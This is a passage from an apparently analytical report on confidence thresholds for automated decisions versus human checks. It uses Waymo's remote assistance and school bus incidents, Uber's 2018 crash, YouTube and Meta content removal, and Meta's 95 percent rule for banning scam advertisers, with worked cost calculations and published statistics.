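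The agents could probably have handled the total number of requests if they had arrived evenly. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, spreading them evenly over six hours would have meant about 19 a minute. If each request took an agent a full minute, 70 agents could have answered 70 a minute. (Waymo gave the figure of 70 two months later, so the number on duty that day may have been different.) But requests don't arrive evenly when a whole district loses power, and the agents were also serving other cities.

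Waymo plans its staffing from request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works when cars run into difficulty independently of one another. A power cut causes the same difficulty for hundreds of cars within minutes, and the resulting delays cause further delays. A car waiting in an intersection blocks the cars behind it, and some of those then need help to get around it. In the invoice example, by contrast, an unread invoice did not stop the clerks from reaching the next one.

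In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars might have had to be freed first. Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also considered whether the power cut had disrupted the wireless connection or the cars were rejecting the human agents' advice. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that requests were backlogged.

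Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. That would have reduced the number of requests without changing any car's threshold. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if the staff become overloaded.

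A Waymo waiting for an answer causes less disruption parked at the kerb, where it delays only its passenger, than stopped in an intersection, where it also holds up other traffic. During the blackout the stalled cars blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, and in Austin a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

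When Waymo's cars hesitate, other people bear some of the harm. This gives Waymo the opposite incentive to the customer-service vendor's, so it may let its cars stop and ask too often.

After the blackout, Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now "refining them to match our current scale". It also began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". With this information, the software can interpret a dark signal with more certainty, so it will request confirmation less often even at the same threshold. But removing a check because the fleet has grown lowers the threshold. Waymo does not say how much of the change comes from each. A lower threshold may well be right, since Waymo describes the 7,000 crossings as successful, which suggests that many of the checks added little.

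### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described what happened next in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

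The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, a fifth passed after it, and nobody was hit.

The car was right to stop and had good reason to ask, but the person's answer led it to break the law. If it had stayed where it was without asking, it would have obeyed the law.

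Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. This kind of bad advice is harder for the software to reject than a suggestion to drive into a cyclist, whom the sensors can detect. If the software asks a question because its data leave a fact uncertain, it has less evidence for overriding the answer.

The car still has some evidence from its sensors, which it should weigh along with the agent's answer. Suppose the sensors put the chance of active signals at 90 percent, and human agents answer correctly 98 percent of the time. In 1,000 stops, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. In the other 100, they correctly answer "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16 percent, are wrong. A car that accepted the answer without considering its sensors would treat a 16 percent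 risk as if it were 2 percent or less.

Waiting for a school bus takes a minute or so, while passing one could kill a child, so a 16 percent risk is far too high. The car could wait until the lights stop flashing, or ask someone else. In the example, a second "No" from an agent judging independently would reduce the risk to about 0.4 percent. But two agents looking at the same poor picture could easily make the same mistake. Waymo has not explained how its software weighed the answer against its own sensor data.

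The NTSB also hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither seems a likely cause. The agent was in Michigan, while the overseas staff whose licences worry Markey work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical delay for its American centres at 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out the whole time.

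Pressure to answer quickly is a more plausible cause, though there is no direct evidence for it. McNamara writes that Waymo measures its human agents on correctness and handling time. Waymo can time every answer but checks correctness only on a sample, so agents may favour speed, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. However, Waymo also takes agents off the job immediately for mistakes and retrains them, which gives them a reason to be careful. Answering questions is the agents' job, unlike the programmers who approved almost every prompt without much attention, but agents can still make mistakes.

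### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since September 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the road.

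Waymo corrected this in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus.

The recall report describes a different failure from the one in January, and it does not mention remote agents or a change in any threshold. By August, the software had become worse at judging one situation, and the car drove on because the software misjudged what that situation required. In January, the software had low confidence and sent the question to a remote agent in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer. Correcting the August fault would not have prevented that error.

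The incidents continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a letter sent to Waymo for NHTSA on 24 November, concerned 19 cases that the Austin school district had documented. Five of the district's cases dated from November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads while students were being picked up and dropped off, but Waymo refused to suspend the service because it believed the update was sufficient and its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

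Waymo has limited where and when its cars drive when it had no fix ready. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed, according to NHTSA. It also tightened its weather limits because cars could drive into standing water. Such limits keep cars out of situations they handle badly without relying on the car's confidence or a person's answer, but they reduce the number of rides.

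On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school bus recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and the inquiry is not a finding that the repair failed. NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident.

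Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta, where schools recorded six violations, depend on people who happen to be watching.

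### "Confidently assertive"

Waymo has also been making its cars less timid in general. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would. Other changes look less welcome. A pedestrian described a Waymo accelerating as soon as he was clear of its front, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

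Ludwick's remark connects the cars' behaviour with throughput more directly than anything else Waymo has published. But there is no public evidence that the more assertive driving caused the incidents in San Francisco or Austin. The cars were too hesitant in the blackout, and the car in the January incident had stopped and moved only after an agent answered it.

The closest link is in the recall report, which says the cars passed school buses to avoid obstructing other vehicles. This resembles Ludwick's reason for making them more assertive. However, the features responsible were older than the August release, and the new prediction method was at fault, according to the report. The timing fits, since San Francisco residents noticed bolder driving that same autumn, but Waymo releases software often and many things changed at once.

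A robotaxi can also drive more assertively without a lower threshold. If it pulls away sooner after a pedestrian has passed, it may be accepting more risk, or it may have become better at predicting where the pedestrian will go.

### The crash record

If Waymo had gained its extra speed by accepting much more risk, its crash rate should have risen. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that now covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

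| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over its first 127 million miles, Waymo had reported 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Its record has since improved while the cars have become more assertive, though the software and the mix of cities have changed too. Serious crashes are also rare, with the latest figures implying about three, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

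Waymo made this comparison itself, and it requires several adjustments. The human figures come from police reports, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to police. This correction could be somewhat wrong in any given city, but it cannot explain an 82 percent gap.

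Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crashes driverless and human-driven cars have, is also consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

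Waymo's smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Those that cause injury are down 48 percent and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Cars that stop unexpectedly would produce this pattern, but the published totals don't show which vehicle hit the other.

These figures are averages over all driving, so they reveal little about the few situations in which the software's confidence is lowest. The known school bus violations caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash record. Koopman estimates, very roughly, that Waymo's cars break the school bus law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do.

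Another rough calculation suggests the opposite, that Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do. School Bus Fleet cites a survey that estimated 39.3 million illegal passes in a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 passes per million miles. At that rate, the 21 million miles that Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026 would have produced about 250 violations, many more than the district has documented. But the district counts only what it can record on its own buses, and Waymo's cars may drive more at night, when there are no school buses. A proper comparison would require data on how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, which nobody has published.

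### Uber's one-second delay

Waymo's threshold governs when a car may proceed, whereas Uber's test cars had a threshold for emergency braking, which Uber set too high. In March 2018 one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found in its 2019 final report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it failed to predict her path.

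The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger, because of concerns about false alarms. That left only 0.2 seconds to brake. At about 40 miles per hour, a car covers nearly 60 feet in one second. Hard braking for the full 1.2 seconds would probably not have prevented the collision, but it could have roughly halved the car's speed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking for whenever Uber's own software was driving.

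Delaying braking until the evidence is stronger raises the threshold for braking, which in a moving car has the same effect as lowering the threshold for driving on. Some caution about false alarms was reasonable, because a needless emergency stop is unpleasant and can cause a rear-end crash. But waiting a second to avoid a jolt makes little sense when the other possible error is hitting a person.

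Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene during the delay, but the software gave no warning then, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Waymo's agent in Michigan at least received a question, whereas Uber's operator had to notice without any prompt, after a long stretch of uneventful driving, that the car needed help.

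## Automatic removal of posts and videos at YouTube and Meta

A post that waits for a moderator keeps collecting views, which does harm if it is a threat or a scam, but removing a harmless post without a check wrongs the person who posted it. YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have both changed their thresholds for automatic removal and published some of the results. YouTube lowered its threshold in 2020, when it sent its reviewers home. Meta raised its threshold in 2025 because it thought it was removing too much.

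### Remove, review or leave up

A classifier, trained on past decisions, scores each item for how likely it is to break a rule. Meta (2022) keeps this prediction separate from the decision. One model estimates whether a post is hate speech, for example, and another system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to reviewers. Meta can therefore change a threshold without touching the classifier. (It has a separate rule for banning advertisers it suspects of fraud, who are also paying customers.)

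Facebook may remove a post at once when its systems rate the post as nearly certain to break a rule. According to Facebook (2020), it ranks less clear-cut posts for human review by how fast they are spreading, how much harm they could do and how likely they are to break a rule. YouTube also acts on a video without human review only when its software has high confidence that the video breaks a rule. In most cases, a trained reviewer looks at a flagged video before YouTube takes any action.

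An unpaid invoice does little harm in a clerk's tray, but a violating post does harm while it waits, and this changes the rule. Let c_w be the cost of a wrongful removal, c_l the cost of a check, and h the harm that a violating post does before a reviewer reaches it. Removing at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and waiting costs c_l + p × h. Removing at once is the better choice when

p ≥ (c_w − c_l)/(c_w + h).

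Suppose a wrongful removal costs $10 and a check costs $1. If waiting does no harm, the threshold for automatic removal is 0.90, the same as under the invoice rule. It falls to 0.75 if a violating post does $2 of harm (h) in the queue, and to 0.60 if it does $5. Posts get more views in a longer queue, which raises h, so a shortage of reviewers lowers the best threshold for posts more than it would for invoices.

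### Counting mistakes

*Precision* is the share of removals that were correct. People can appeal when their posts are removed, so the platform learns of some wrongful removals without searching for them. To estimate the rest, Meta's staff re-examine a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements.

A threat that a platform fails to remove produces no appeal, so the platform has to estimate how much it missed. One measure is *prevalence*, the share of all views that are of violating content. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that Meta samples views instead of posts because a million people may see one post while nobody sees another. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the "Violative View Rate", in Google's *Transparency Report*.

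Violations are so rare that measuring their prevalence requires a very large sample. If 0.065 percent of views are of violating content, reviewers would have to label about a million randomly chosen views to estimate that figure to within 0.005 percentage points. Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. The system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) does the same and has a language model label the sample.

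Platforms used to emphasize a measure that is easier to calculate, the proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, it had passed 97 percent by 2021. The rate leaves out posts that were never removed, so it doesn't show how much of all hate speech Facebook caught. A platform that found and removed one post by itself, and missed a million others, would score 100 percent. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important measure.

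### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube lost much of its review capacity in March 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home. The company could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose automatic removal "because responsibility is our top priority".

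The table compares the quarters before and after the change with a later quarter from Google's *Transparency Report*. For the first quarter of 2020, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives 6.1 million removals and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

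| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.1 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 369,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 46,000 |
| Reinstated, share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| Reinstated, share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The extra removals were less accurate than the usual ones. YouTube removed between 5.3 and 5.8 million more videos than in the previous quarter and reinstated 120,000 more. The additional reinstatements were just over 2 percent of the extra removals, about three times the earlier reinstatement rate.

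The number of reinstated videos is only a minimum for the number of mistakes, because creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals. Half of those appeals succeeded. If the other removals had been wrong as often, YouTube would have taken down more than five million videos by mistake. The true number was probably far lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for most videos removed without human review, which was fair to creators and also gave them less reason to appeal.

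One detail in YouTube's account suggests that the number of mistakes was well above 161,000. Each quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. With so many reviewers at home, some videos they would have cleared must have been removed without review. If a million such videos were removed, YouTube reinstated only about one in six.

Over-removal may still have been right. When nobody is available to check a video, the choice is between removing it and leaving it up, and removing is better when

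p ≥ c_w/(c_w + H),

where H is the harm that a violating video does if it stays up. If that harm is nine times the cost of a wrongful removal, the threshold is only 0.10. YouTube accepted the least accuracy where it feared misses most. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and YouTube acknowledged that more harmless videos came down in this area and in child safety.

Unlike YouTube, Facebook apparently removed less of some kinds of harmful content that spring. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reports that Facebook's removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half and those related to suicide by 79 percent. Its software probably could not judge such posts well enough without people, since it is hard to believe that Facebook considered them less harmful than YouTube did.

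In September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing reviewers back because machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" (Tubefilter, 2020). In the later quarter in the table, YouTube removed four-fifths as many videos as in spring 2020 but reinstated fewer than a third as many, although more people appealed. The returning reviewers and better software could both have reduced reinstatements, but so could stricter handling of appeals.

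### Meta removes less

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), presented the January 2025 change as a return to the company's "roots around free expression". Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company responded by switching off automated systems that made too many mistakes, giving other classifiers more information, and requiring more confidence before a removal, sometimes with extra layers of review. The extra information improves a classifier, while raising the threshold or switching off a system makes Meta act less often.

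Meta also began to rely more on user reports before acting on less serious violations. Under the new policy, a borderline insult that the ordinary pipeline would have sent to a reviewer may stay up because nobody reports it.

Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter they were down by more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 precision was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

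But, as Social Media Today objected, a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes even if its accuracy stays the same. Meta's removals did fall sharply. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports that proactive removals for violence, hateful conduct and bullying fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group critical of Meta, took these figures from Meta's own reports. Facebook's spam removals also halved, from 730 million to 366 million a quarter, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

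A rough calculation suggests that Meta's removals probably became more accurate as well as less frequent. Suppose Meta used to make 100 removals, of which 15 were wrong, the middle of its own estimate. If it now makes 50 and its mistakes have fallen by three-quarters, about 4 are wrong. Precision has then risen from 85 to about 92 percent, close to the figures Meta reports.

Correct removals, however, have fallen from 85 to about 46. The 50 removals that Meta gave up consisted of about 11 mistakes and 39 correct decisions. For each mistake it avoids, more than three violations stay up, at least until somebody reports them. Making that trade is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal does more than three times as much harm as a missed violation. (The calculation combines American mistakes with removals in three policy areas, so it is no more than a guide.)

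CCDH found that proactive removals fell by almost 18 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, too few to make up the difference.

### Three times as many violent posts

Meta argues that the change did little harm because prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The largest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives those for late 2025.

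| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

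Prevalence has tripled. Someone who sees 300 posts a day would have seen one such post every five days in late 2024 and now sees about three in the same period. The higher threshold explains only part of this increase. War and disaster also put more violence in front of people, and a change in labelling can raise the figure even if people see the same posts. But Meta attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The fall at the end of that year came from adjusting the automatic systems, so prevalence evidently responds to how readily they act.

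Bullying on Facebook rose much less, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, which Meta put down to a spike in March.

### The rules changed as well

Stable prevalence of hateful content is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta changed its definition of such content in the same month. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, makes the same point about definitions. Meta's rules now allow statements such as "immigrants are criminals" and "gay people are sinners", according to documents that an Australian public inquiry examined in July 2026. If, for example, the new rules allow a quarter of what used to count as hateful, constant prevalence means users see a third more of what the old rules covered.

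The change of rules also makes the fall in removals harder to interpret. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports the size of the fall. Part of it comes from posts that no longer break a rule, and part from posts that still break one but that Meta no longer looks for, or no longer removes at the same score. Meta has not published how much of the fall comes from each.

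Precision has a different weakness. Meta gives one average for each platform, but removals just above the threshold are less accurate than that average, and whole categories may be too. Suppose nine in ten removals are of obvious violations and 97 percent of those are correct. Overall precision would still be about 90 percent if only 30 percent of the remaining removals were correct, so the average would not show that most removals in that group were wrong.

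All these figures come from Meta, so CCDH's June 2026 study is a useful outside check. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of Congress. ASIS International reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content.

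| | Before, share of comments | After, share of comments | Change in number | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 0.08% | 0.14% | ×4.2 | ×1.7 |
| Hateful comments | 0.31% | 0.54% | ×4.3 | ×1.7 |
| Bullying | 0.71% | 0.71% | ×2.5 | ×1.0 |

Most of the increase in number therefore came from the larger volume of comments. Bullying did not rise as a share of comments, though Meta had cut back its enforcement there too. Threats and hateful comments did rise as a share, and weaker enforcement and the angrier politics of early 2025 are both plausible causes. CCDH estimates that its classification is about 79 percent accurate, so each figure may be off. Meta questioned the report's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, since comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

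### Fewer people in the middle

In March 2026 Meta announced that newer AI systems would take over more of its enforcement and that it would rely less on outside companies for reviewers, OnMSFT reported. By June AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted to replace more than 90 percent of the review work for some formats by the end of the year. The same reporting put the possible savings at billions of dollars a year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

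Since early 2025, Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the review queue when the posts are very unlikely to break a rule. The pipeline then removes posts above an upper threshold and dismisses cases below a lower one, so reviewers see only the posts that fall between the two. When a model wrongly dismisses a case, the violating post stays online, and the person who posted it has no reason to appeal.

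Meta has some evidence that the new models are better than the people they replace. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in a test on adult sexual solicitation, the models caught more than twice as much violating content as reviewers did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60 percent. Changing an existing system's threshold can't achieve both improvements. But Meta chose which tests to publish and does not define the mistake rate.

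Live use has produced similar results. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, and its overall precision did not decline. But Meta had announced in March that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, beginning with the report that gave the second-quarter figure. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, they may miss the same violations both times, and measured prevalence would fall without any real improvement.

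Hate speech is harder to moderate automatically than nudity. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, of which about 0.29 percent were hateful. They ran the best available classifier for each language, and no threshold caught a high share of the hate speech with high precision. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores, so a platform that removed everything in that range would take down roughly 21 other tweets for each hateful one. Many of those other tweets were merely rude, or quoted hate speech to criticize it. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without giving it examples. It caught much of the hate speech, but with very low precision.

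Meta's newer models, which it trains and tests on its own rules, may do considerably better. Still, the classifiers Tonneau and colleagues used were good enough to rank tweets for human review. They simulated reviewers who started with the tweets that ranked highest on classifier score and early engagement combined. At Twitter's reported staffing, this would have prevented only about a quarter of the exposure to hate speech, but with more reviewers it would have prevented much more. They conclude that review capacity was the main limit, which is a reason to use AI to direct reviewers instead of replacing them.

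Meta says people will still make the most complex decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. It also keeps experts to train the models and measure their results. Those experts will need a steady supply of independent human judgments, which until now have been a by-product of ordinary review.

### Forty-eight hours to decide

A legal deadline limits how long a platform can defer a decision. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, that was published without the consent of the person it shows, within 48 hours of a valid request from that person. Platforms have had to comply since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement.

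If a platform receives 1,000 requests a day and its reviewers can check 800, the backlog reaches two days' work on the eighth day. After that, the platform can meet the deadline only by deciding 200 requests a day without a proper check.

A platform has good reason to grant every removal request. It risks a penalty if it ignores a valid one, while the Act protects it when it removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. If a wrongful removal costs the platform $1 in goodwill and a missed one costs it $99 in expected penalties, the formula for an unchecked video gives a threshold of 0.01.

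Such a low threshold may be right for these images because they spread quickly and nobody can retrieve them, whereas a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake. The danger is false requests, for instance from a politician who wants an embarrassing but lawful photograph removed. The Act does not require platforms to let the person who posted the image appeal.

Evidence from Germany suggests that a deadline has little effect if nobody enforces it. When Tonneau and colleagues collected the tweets for their study, German law required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Yet they found no detectable difference between languages in how often hateful tweets were removed, though they could have detected only a large one. Overall, 80 percent of hateful tweets were still online after five months.

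Tonneau and colleagues estimate that enough review to prevent 80 percent of exposure to hate speech in German would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine. For English, it would have cost about 1.3 percent of Twitter's revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10 percent. But a company will compare the cost of review with the fine it expects, not the maximum. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of paying the full 10 percent, the expected fine would be 1 percent of revenue, and skipping the review would be cheaper.

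### Error rates the EU requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by language. Meta has moved its own enforcement reports to the same schedule.

The breakdown by language is useful because a classifier can work well in English and badly in other languages. But the Act itself does not say how to calculate an error rate. Counting only successful appeals would have given YouTube a rate of 1.4 percent in spring 2020, while re-examining a sample of removals gave Facebook nearly 10 percent in late 2025. The difference in method could explain most of that gap. Neither method counts violations that the software left up or measures the error rate just above the threshold.

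The Act also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, which a platform may not leave to software alone. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too, so a violation that a model wrongly dismissed can still reach staff if the person who reported it files a complaint.

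## Meta's 95 percent rule for banning advertisers

Meta loses a paying customer when it bans an advertiser, but loses little income when it removes an ordinary post. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents showing that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain they were committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising at a higher price. The Pulitzer Prizes later honoured Horwitz and a colleague, Engen Tham, for their reporting on Meta, and published the articles in full.

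Meta's users saw about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, according to a document from December 2024. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year, according to another document. A broader projection, which included illegal gambling and other banned goods, was $16 billion, or 10.1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said Meta had made the estimate to justify its planned spending on enforcement.

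### What 95 percent implies

Let b be the cost of banning an honest advertiser, h the cost of missing a fraudster and p the probability of fraud. As with a video that nobody can check, acting is the better choice when

p ≥ b/(b + h).

A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right only if a wrongful ban (b) is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (h). If the two mistakes were equally bad, Meta should ban anyone more likely than not to be a fraudster.

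Suppose Meta's systems suspect 1,000 advertisers, with calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00, so that 750 are fraudsters.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Fraudsters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | about 97 | about 3 | about 653 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 190 | 10 | 560 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 360 | 40 | 390 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 750 | 250 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would ban about 12 more fraudsters for each additional honest advertiser banned. By setting the threshold at 0.95, Meta treats that as a bad trade.

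A wrongful ban can seriously hurt a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook. But if the ban costs the business $1,000, the 95 percent rule implies that a missed fraudster does only about $53 of harm. Victims of investment scams often lose far more. The FBI seized $214 million in one stock fraud case in which the fraudsters found victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

The rule is easier to defend if bans don't work well, because h should include only the harm that a ban prevents. Rhode Island's lawsuit against Meta alleges that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it has a new email address or phone number (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). If the two mistakes are equally bad but a ban prevents only half of the harm, the right threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

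A high threshold would also make sense if people checked the advertisers just below it, but the documents describe charging those advertisers more, not checking them. With such checks, the invoice rule would set the threshold at 0.95 if a check cost a twentieth as much as a wrongful ban and the fraudster did little harm before the check.

### A higher price instead of a ban

Advertisers on Meta's platforms bid against each other in an auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the odds that each advertiser is a fraudster. Since 2024, suspected fraudsters below the ban threshold have had to pay more to win, which the documents call "penalty bids".

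Meta sells fewer ads to these suspects but earns more from each ad. If the penalty cut a suspect's ads by 20 percent and raised the price of the rest by 10 percent, Meta's income from that suspect would fall by 12 percent. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The lower revenue is evidence that Meta didn't introduce the penalty to make money, but the tests as Stone described them don't show whether a ban would have been better.

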